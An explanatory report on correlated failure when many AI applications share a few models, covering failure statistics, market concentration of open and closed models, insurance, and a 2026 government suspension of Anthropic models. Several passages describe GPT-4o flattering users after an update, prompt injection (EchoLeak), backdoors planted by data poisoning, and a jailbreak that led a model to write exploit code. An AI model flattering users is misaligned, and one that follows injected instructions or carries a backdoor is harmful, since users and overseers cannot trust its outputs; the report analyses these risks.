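# Correlated failure when many AI applications share a few closed or open models

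## What does it mean for AI applications to fail together?

Correlated failure is the tendency of several systems to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Thousands of AI applications, from customer-service chat windows to coding tools, run on a small number of large models, so a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. Such a fault is a common cause, which is a single fault, event or ingredient that makes several systems fail together. Researchers call it a monoculture, a term from farming, when many users depend on the same model or on models that share a component.

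### Shared models, closed and open

The shared models are foundation models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) chose this term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a neural network, a program made of many simple processing units in layers. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Training adjusts the weights example by example, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so most firms start from someone else's model.

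A firm can adapt such a model by writing instructions for it, which does not change the weights. It can also fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, which does change them. The original model is called the base model, and anything developers make from its weights is a derivative.

Models are either closed or open, depending on who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and customers reach the model through an API, a connection to the developer's or a partner's servers. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind the best-known chat products are closed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model more broadly, as one that accepts text, puts it through a hidden procedure, and returns text. The procedure may include several models, as well as filters before and after them.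 Customers of a closed model therefore share both the weights and whatever the developer has placed around them, and they cannot see when any of it changes.

Under the same paper's definition, an open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces the model can process), a description of its design and enough code to run it. Much of the Qwen and DeepSeek model families is open-weight. Anyone may download these models, run them on their own machines and modify them. The developer need not publish the training data and cannot recall the weights after release.

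### Five kinds of shared failure

The simplest way for AI applications to fail together is an outage. Suppose a pharmacy chain's refill assistant and an airline's rebooking assistant both call the same closed model. If the developer's servers go down, both assistants stop working, even though the firms share no staff, customers or code. Everyone notices an outage immediately, and most firms know how to respond to one, even if they have not prepared for it.

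Wrong answers are harder to notice than outages. If a model cannot understand a particular accent, every voice assistant that uses it will misunderstand the same speaker, and switching between those assistants will not help. Similar failures already happen across vendors. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a Stanford study of nine commercial text, image and speech models from 2020 to 2022, using about 1.7 million data points. In every setting, the team found people whom all the available models misclassified, and the models failed or succeeded together more often than a baseline predicted. The vendors did not disclose their training data or underlying models, so the team could show that the failures coincided but not why.

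Applications can also be vulnerable to the same attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a reported flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. The flaw was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open or approve anything. An attack that works on such a product works against every organisation that uses it in the same way. Part of the weakness may come from the application's design. The programmer Simon Willison argues that any AI agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection. His argument holds whichever model the agent uses.

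Testing is least likely to find planted behaviour, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might write sound code except when a file mentions a certain company, and then leave a security hole. Every coding tool that runs on the model would have this flaw, and testers who did not know the trigger would miss it. An attacker might plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding material to the training data to change what the trained model does. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) lists poisoning among the systemic risks of wide reliance on foundation models, along with the errors that downstream models inherit.

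Finally, an update can change how a model behaves. Amazon's service for judging the sentiment of a text became more accurate between 2020 and 2021, according to Stanford HAI. Customers of such a hosted service may get different answers without having changed anything themselves. Even an update that improves a model on average can do harm, because a firm may have written its instructions and checks around the old behaviour. The gains can also miss the people who need them. When one model in the Stanford data improved, it mostly benefited people whom the other vendors' models already classified correctly.

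Outages and unannounced updates depend on a central operator, so they threaten users of closed models far more than firms that run a downloaded copy. Wrong answers, vulnerabilities and planted behaviour can come from the weights, so applications that share a model can share these problems whether the model is closed or open. Using different models does not guarantee that applications will fail separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents will fail in more similar ways because their models' training data overlaps heavily and new models are trained on text written by older ones.

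### What correlation changes and what it leaves alone

If two applications each fail on 1% of days and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. If every failure comes from a model they share, both will be down on one day in 100. The error correlation, ρ (rho), measures where a pair falls between these cases, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. If each application fails with probability p, both fail with probability p² + ρp(1−p). At ρ = 0.1, this gives about one day in 920, eleven times as often as with unrelated failures.

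The same reasoning extends to any number N of applications. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if application i fails on a given day and 0 if it does not. The day's total number of failures, S, is the sum of all the Xᵢ. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated, so the average of S is Np. With 1,000 applications and p = 1%, that is an average of 10 failures a day.

Correlation alters the spread around that average. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which for a single application is p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of terms. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and for two applications with the same p it is ρp(1−p). There are N variances and N(N−1) ordered pairs, so

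Var(S) = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ].

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to read because it is in failures per day. Correlation increases the variance through the factor in square brackets. With 1,000 applications, even a correlation of 0.1 makes the variance about a hundred times what it would be if failures were independent, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 999.

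One can also ask how many fully independent applications would give the same spread. The share of applications that fail on a given day is S/N, and its variance is p(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]/N. For n independent applications the variance of that share would be p(1−p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

n = N/[1 + (N−1)ρ].

| 1,000 applications, each failing on 1% of days | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Effective number |
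|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10 | about 3 | 1,000 |
| Weakly correlated (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | about 32 | about 10 |
| All fail together (ρ = 1) | 10 | about 99 | 1 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a thousand applications spread risk no better than ten independent ones. The effective number of independent applications approaches 1/ρ as the number of applications N grows, so ten thousand applications at the same correlation would still count as about ten. Spreading the risk further requires a lower correlation.

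The formula holds p fixed, but a firm's choice of model also changes p. A large developer may keep its service running better than a small firm could, so a monoculture could bring fewer failures in total but worse bad days. The formula also doesn't show how severe a bad day is. Suppose that on about one day in a thousand a common cause takes down all 1,000 applications, and that on other days each fails independently with a probability of 0.9%. Alternatively, suppose that about 109 applications fail together on one day in eleven, and none fail on other days. Both patterns average about 10 failures a day, with ρ = 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32, but the first produces a total blackout every two or three years and the second a moderate nuisance several times a month. Anyone comparing release regimes therefore needs to know how many applications the worst common cause would take down,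 as well as the correlation.

### When the spread matters

When AI applications fail together, the harm is often no greater than if they had failed at different times. A shop that loses $1,000 whenever its chatbot is down loses the same amount whether or not a thousand other chatbots are down too. Failing together starts to matter when other applications' failures make one's own worse.

This happens, for one thing, when substitutes run out. Suppose spare staff can stand in for 50 failed applications a day. If failures are independent, the staff will practically never fall short, since even 30 failures in a day would happen less than once in a thousand years. If all the applications fail together, 950 go uncovered on one day in a hundred. Of the two patterns with ρ = 0.1, the blackout pattern leaves 950 uncovered once every few years, while the other leaves 59 uncovered every eleventh day,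 when 109 applications fail. Averaged over time, the second pattern leaves more than five times as many applications uncovered, because it exceeds the spare capacity much more often.

Losses may also grow faster than the number of failures. A hospital that loses its scheduling tool can phone its patients, but if every hospital in a region loses its tool at once, they may have to send patients away. A rough model sets the day's loss equal to the square of the number of failures, so the average loss is the variance of that number plus its squared mean. With an average of 10 failures in each case, the average loss is about 110 units if failures are independent, about 1,100 at ρ = 0.1, and 10,000 if the applications always fail together.

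This spread affects insurers most directly, because they must pay all the claims from a shared failure at once. Suppose an insurer pays one unit for each failed application and collects premiums to cover an average of 10 units a day. A reserve of 30 units would last for centuries if failures were independent, but the insurer would need 1,000 if all the applications failed together. Leung and colleagues list independent losses among six conditions for insurability. They judge that the failure of a widely used foundation model breaks this condition, along with those of a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found eight products that claim to cover a model's fabricated answers but no public product that covers a wave of claims across many insured firms after one model fails. They worked from public materials,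 mostly insurers' own product descriptions, so what insurers would pay may differ from what they claim to cover.

Insurers also distinguish a single large loss from many simultaneous ones. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not an upstream failure that produced a thousand losses at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Chubb, a large insurer, has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause "widespread" ones. An insurer can balance hurricanes in one country against earthquakes in another, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re expects flaws in widely adopted models to cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re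 identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

In a report covered by Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Kalinich and his co-authors draw a comparison with terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001, when insured losses of more than $40 billion led insurers to restrict cover until governments backed it. Some in the industry think the warnings are overstated, and point out that AIUC, a firm that sells AI insurance, gains from demand for specialist cover. That is a fair reason to discount the size of the forecasts, but insurers still need larger reserves when claims arrive together.

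### From cornfields to foundation models

Farmers faced correlated failure long before software engineers did. Seed companies in the United States used to pay workers to remove the tassels from corn plants by hand so that the plants would not pollinate themselves. From the early 1960s, many companies avoided this work by switching to plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. A plant inherits its cytoplasm, the material around the cell nucleus, from its seed parent. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the American crop had the Texas cytoplasm. A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, previously a minor disease in the country, was especially destructive to these plants.

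The 1970 southern corn leaf blight epidemic lasted a single year. It destroyed about 15% of the crop at a cost of $1 billion, according to Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16%, or $8 billion in current terms. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, a farming magazine's retrospective, gives 25%.

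In the spring of 1970, the plant pathologist Art Hooker acknowledged that seed companies used many different inbred lines, which gave the hybrids genetic variety, yet most of the seed shared one cytoplasm. The hybrids varied in a part of the plant that did not affect their vulnerability to this fungus. Nobody intended to create the weakness. Jerald Pataky, another plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, traces it to a series of technical changes, each of which solved a particular production problem.

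Computer security researchers took up the analogy in 2003, when *CyberInsecurity*, by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, blamed the internet's weakness on Microsoft's operating-system monopoly and the complexity of its code. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that it would scramble the code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, as eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounts. An attack that works on one copy of a scrambled program may then fail on the next. Geer felt vindicated, though he still thought the risks of the near-monopoly were unchanged. Scrambling the code added some variety among copies of Windows without reducing the number of people who used it.

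Two publications brought the idea to AI in 2021. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from the concern that lenders or employers who all use one screening algorithm will fail together when conditions change, and proves that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without such a shock. Bommasani and colleagues described "homogenization", the growing sameness of the methods behind AI systems. In their account, machine learning gave many applications the same learning algorithms, deep learning gave them the same network designs, and foundation models gave them the same model. They noted that one improvement to the model can help everything built on it, but warned that adapted models also inherit its flaws, which they compared to a manufacturing fault in a part that many cars or aeroplanes use. They offered little measurement of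 this, and asked for research on how far shared training data causes uniform failures in adapted models.

Hooker's observation about corn also applies to AI. Counting applications is a poor way to measure how widely risk is spread, and counting differently named models may be little better if they share the same weights or training text. The question is therefore whether closed or open-weight release makes users' failures more independent. A closed model has one operator, whose mistakes and repairs can both reach every customer in an afternoon. Each copy of an open-weight model has its own operator. The operators' servers may fail separately, but every copy includes any flaw in the released weights, and nobody can reach all the copies to remove it.

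## How many separate models do applications rest on?

The simplest way to measure how widely applications spread their risk is to square each supplier's market share and add the squares. Economists call this measure of concentration the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is 1 when one supplier has the whole market, and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 when four suppliers have a quarter each. The inverse of the index, 4 in the second case, is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same concentration.

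Under a strong assumption, this inverse is also the effective number of independent applications. Let supplier i serve a share sᵢ of a large number of applications. Suppose its model fails with probability p on a given day, takes down every application that uses it, and fails independently of the other suppliers' models. The share of applications that fail is then a weighted sum of independent failures, and its variance is p(1−p) times the sum of the sᵢ². Setting this equal to p(1−p)/n, as before, gives

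n = 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …).

A thousand applications on four equal suppliers therefore spread risk no better than four independent applications.

### Two pictures of the open-weight market

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on a website called Hugging Face, which records how often people download each model and, if the uploader says so, which base model it came from. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used these records to follow about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. In January 2024, Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new derivatives. By February 2026 their share was 69%. Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%, while Google's Gemma models held about 10% over the past year. These shares give an index of

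0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10² ≈ 0.50,

or about two equal suppliers. The remaining tenth of the market can add no more than 0.01, and Qwen alone contributes 0.48, so errors in the smaller shares would hardly change the answer.

Open-weight models were concentrated before Qwen took the lead. The French company Mistral had 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. That share alone puts the index above 0.32 and the number of equal suppliers at three or fewer. At Meta's peak, the number of equal suppliers was at most five. The leader changed twice in under three years, but the older derivatives did not disappear.

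Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models on many companies' servers and counts the tokens, or pieces of text, that each model processes. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model traffic, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released the month before. Those two shares contribute 0.17 to the index, and the rest of the market could raise it to at most 0.27, which is equivalent to between four and six equally sized suppliers.

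Open-model traffic on OpenRouter has become less concentrated since June 2025, when DeepSeek processed 75.6% of tokens, a concentration equivalent to fewer than two equal suppliers, while Qwen's share of new derivatives has grown. Llama's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, yet it kept about a tenth of new derivatives. The two measures probably differ because a firm renting a hosted model can often switch by editing a setting, whereas a firm that has fine-tuned a model must repeat the training and tests.

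OpenRouter's figures are a sample of one kind of hosted use. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand only the top ten open models each month, so a developer whose traffic is spread over many models, as Qwen's may be, will look smaller than it is. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) rejected OpenRouter as a source for *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they judged its models and users too limited and its numbers skewed towards models that customers cannot reach through an API elsewhere. Even so, these limitations are unlikely to account for a swing from 75.6% to 31.1%, and OpenRouter's data are the better guide to which models are answering requests today.

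### Why counts of Qwen derivatives differ

In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the Hugging Face report. Google had 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. If these three were the whole market, the concentration index would be 0.39, equivalent to about 2.6 equal suppliers, and including smaller developers would raise the number of equal suppliers. The totals are less concentrated than the monthly figures because they include derivatives made when Llama was the usual choice. Qwen's lead is recent. At the reported 180 to 210 new repositories a day, people created at least a quarter of its derivatives in the first seven months of 2026.

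Alibaba's own figure is about twice as large. In an emailed statement, it claimed more than 300,000 derivatives from over 460 open Qwen models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud business and gains from being seen as the standard choice, and Rai's article gives no method for the number. The two figures may differ because they cover different sites. The Chinese trade-promotion council CCPIT presents the 151,448 as the number on Hugging Face "alone", which suggests that Alibaba also counts models hosted elsewhere.

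Counts differ even within Hugging Face. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Uploaders may add a tag for various reasons, including to attract searches.

Another choice is whether to count derivatives of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed copies, but 146 descendants across all generations. Counting only the children would miss about seven-eighths of the descendants. Some trees in the data are nearly 40 generations deep.

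Compressed copies are the other big source of disagreement. Volunteers convert popular models to GGUF, a file format that lets people run them on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a secondhand digest of the August report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's team published only 54. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies, and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, because they want to know which models people choose to build on. Someone tracing a flaw would want to include the compressed copies, since they have nearly the same weights as the original and probably much the same faults. The larger counts can therefore be useful, though they measure how many copies exist, not how many people use them.

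### Closed models

There is no comparable public record for closed models, because outsiders cannot count customers' requests. Longpre and colleagues cite another study's estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, but the estimate is not broken down by developer.

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of third-party models. The concentration index would be about 0.065 if those three had equal shares and every other supplier was tiny, and about 0.19 if one of them had nearly all of the 44%. British finance therefore had the equivalent of between five and fifteen equal suppliers. That is less concentrated than one might expect from Qwen's position, but the survey's third-party models may be open or closed and need not be language models. The survey is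 also two years old, and market shares can change quickly. Xiaomi gained a quarter of one service's open-model traffic within weeks.

The 80% estimate still allows a useful calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three closed developers divide the closed market equally, so that its index is 0.33. With closed models at 80% of usage and open ones at 20%, the index for the whole market is

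0.8² × 0.33 + 0.2² × (open index).

The open index from OpenRouter is between 0.17 and 0.27, so the total is about 0.22, or roughly four and a half equal suppliers. Without the open models there would be three. Open models would add one and a half equal suppliers with only a fifth of the usage, and their own concentration would matter little because the formula multiplies their index by 0.04. The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because this calculation assumes that no company supplies both closed and open models, but Google sells the closed Gemini models and releases the open Gemma ones, and OpenAI also releases open-weight models.

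Weighting the market by revenue instead gives about 3.3 equal suppliers under the same assumptions, barely more than for the closed developers alone. Usage is the better weight for failures, because an application that runs on a free model can break as badly as one that runs on an expensive model.

### What counts as one model

All these figures treat a company as one supplier, but companies release many models. Qwen3, one generation of the Qwen family, has 66 versions. Each has its own weights, so a backdoor in one may not be in another. Splitting Qwen's 69% share evenly over 66 versions would reduce its contribution to the index from 0.48 to 0.007, but actual downloads are concentrated in a few models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six competing developers combined.

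Longpre and colleagues' data show the shares of both individual models and accounts in a single set of downloads. They counted one download per user per day for models of every kind, including image and speech models, and looked at models less than a year old in the year to August 2025. The most downloaded model, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of the total. The account with the largest share, 16.4%, belonged to a community that repackages other people's models. Qwen's own account had 4.6%. This is compatible with Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives because the download figure comes from an earlier period, includes many models that are not language models, and counts repackaged copies of Qwen under the accounts that repackaged them.

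| Market and period | What counts as one supplier | Concentration index | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of open language models, February 2026 | Developer of the base model | about 0.50 | about 2 |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Developer | 0.17 to 0.27 | 4 to 6 |
| Third-party models in British finance, 2024 | Supplier | 0.065 to 0.19 | 5 to 15 |
| Downloads of recent open models of all kinds, to August 2025 | Account that published the model | 0.05 to 0.06 | about 20 |
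| The same downloads | Single model | below 0.01 | over 100 |

The sources do not give every supplier's share, so the ranges cover the possible sizes of the missing ones. The last two rows count the same downloads at two different levels, and the result changes from about twenty suppliers to more than a hundred. At both levels, concentration fell for several years and began to rise again in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

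The row to use depends on the fault. If Alibaba stopped releasing open models or changed their licences, every firm that builds on Qwen would be affected, so the company is the right unit to count. If a whole generation of models shares a flaw from its training data, the right unit is the model family. A backdoor planted in one set of weights affects only people who use those weights or models derived from them. The same choice arises with closed developers, since each usually sells several models of different sizes and ages. An outage may stop all of a developer's models at once, while a wrong answer may come from only one.

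The choice of unit is really an assumption about correlation. Let H be the concentration index by company, w the average error correlation between two applications that use the same company's models, and a the correlation between applications that use different companies' models. Two applications picked at random rely on the same company with probability H. For a large number of applications the effective number is then

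n ≈ 1/[wH + a(1 − H)].

Counting companies assumes that w = 1 and a = 0, which gives an effective number of two when H = 0.5. If models from the same company share only some of their failures, say w = 0.4, the effective number rises to five. If failures are also correlated between companies, say a = 0.2, it falls to about 3.3. These values are invented, but they show why market shares alone cannot determine the effective number.

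A model's origin can also be unclear from its name. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by further training a Qwen model on the output of its own R1 model. It had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026, and a table of market shares could reasonably list it under either DeepSeek or Qwen. A fault might come from either the Qwen model or R1, though how many of a base model's flaws survive such training is a separate question. The AI Wire says most American open releases with more than 100 billion weights are built on Chinese models, so a firm that avoids Chinese developers by name may still depend on their weights.

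Laufer and colleagues could trace only the links between models that uploaders had recorded. Different sizes of a model often have no recorded link, so their method treats Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated. They found that models in the same tree of recorded links resemble one another more than random pairs do, but they compared descriptions, such as licence, language and task, not the models' mistakes.

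### Downloads and derivatives are not deployments

None of these records shows how many applications depend on a model. A download on Hugging Face is a request for a particular file, and Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the site's public counts do not separate people from automated programs. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers' automatic tests run, although hardly anybody uses that model for anything else. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from a copy on its own servers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but argue that the available usage data follow broadly the same trends as downloads. Their OpenRouter figures support this for the rise of Chinese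 models, but much less for the ranking of developers.

Download counts especially understate the use of large models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. Few firms can run the largest models, so a handful of hosting companies download them and serve everyone else. DeepSeek's models had 128.2 million downloads by January 2026, a small fraction of Qwen's total, but they processed nearly a third of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter.

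Download totals also vary with who is counting. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads of its open models in six months, but Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February 2026, and at that rate 3 billion would take more than a year and a half. Alibaba may be including other sites and kinds of model, and growth since February would explain part of the gap. Hugging Face said in March that its 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Hugging Face probably took its figure from theirs and so overstated the concentration.

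Counting derivatives has the opposite weakness, because each counts as one whether it serves a million people or nobody. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A widely used product may add one derivative to the count, or none if its maker keeps the weights private. Composer, the coding tool Cursor's model, is fine-tuned from a large Chinese base model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, and people can use Composer to write software without having heard of the base model.

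A company's chat assistant often also needs a second, much smaller model, which turns documents into lists of numbers so that the assistant can search them by meaning. One of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, more than the whole Qwen family had accumulated by March. Lambert and Brand exclude such models because they do not write text. Two assistants built on different language models could both rely on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and both might give a wrong answer if it failed to find the right document.

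## What happens to applications when a closed model is withdrawn or changed?

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer or a partner runs, where filters check the text and the model produces an answer. A change to any of these steps affects every customer at once, whether the developer makes it by choice, by mistake or on a government's orders.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

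Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

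The US government's order did not cover American users, but they lost the models too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order arrived. He then got an error message directing him to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

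Customers who bought the models through other companies also lost access. Amazon's cloud service withdrew both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant.

The Commerce Department could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order's legal basis was uncertain, because US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners'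 use of American software over the internet. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

Rozenshtein also points out that a control on the weights alone would not have reached ordinary users, who never receive them. The government got a worldwide shutdown by controlling access to the running model, and it needed to write to only one company.

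The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as enabling a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Firms that used Fable 5 had no part in this argument and could not examine the evidence or keep the model running while others examined it.

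On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

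### What broke, and what did not

When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers' automated tasks stopped partway through, and companies hurried to replace it with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported new doubts about the reliability of American AI services and an opening for Chinese competitors.

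One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and the order applied directly to some of its software developers, who are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and called the model integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export-control category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

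Legion had a reason to describe the harm as strongly as it could, because it planned to ask for an injunction. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which is little time for a product to come to depend on it. Legion's claim that it lost competitive ground is more plausible, but every competitor that used Fable 5 lost it on the same evening, so Legion can only have fallen behind firms that used something else. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The courts never answered, because Legion dropped the case within days of the controls ending (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

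The damage was limited mainly because substitutes were available. The order covered one underlying model, and Anthropic's other models and those of every other developer kept working. The timing also helped. If firms had been building on the model for a year before the government withdrew it, far more of them would have had products that worked properly only with that model.

Anthropic's error message and Amazon's notice both directed customers to Opus 4.8 as a substitute. Cosmic, a software platform whose customers run AI agents, says in its notice *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that the agents it moved automatically also went to Opus 4.8. If thousands of firms have the same backup, it becomes another common cause of failure because their combined traffic can overload it.

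Traffic displaced from Fable 5 may have caused errors on Opus 4.8 on 12 June. Anthropic began investigating the errors four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5, and they lasted 12 minutes according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). But Anthropic gave no cause, and IsDown lists six other incidents with Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before, so the timing alone is weak evidence that displaced traffic was responsible.

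### When the service keeps running

A withdrawn model returns an error, which a customer's software can detect. A model whose behaviour has changed still returns answers.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In two accounts over the following week, OpenAI said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Training rewards a model for answers that score well, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery.

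OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and so did trials with a small number of users. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. Otherwise unrelated people received flattering advice that weekend because they used the same model, and most could not have known that it had changed.

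A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run Claude that lowered the quality of its answers in August and early September. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version that accepts much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes made the software choose the wrong next token.

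Most customers who used Claude through cloud partners were not affected by these faults. On Amazon's service, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, and Anthropic reported that the other two faults did not affect its partners' platforms. A second route to the same model therefore protected customers from faults in Anthropic's own servers, but not from the June 2026 order, which applied to the model itself.

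The filters around a model can change too. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, it had a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the jailbreak from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests instead, and users are told when this happens. A coding tool that called Fable 5 in both June and July would have had more of its requests answered by a different model in July, even though it was using the same model name.

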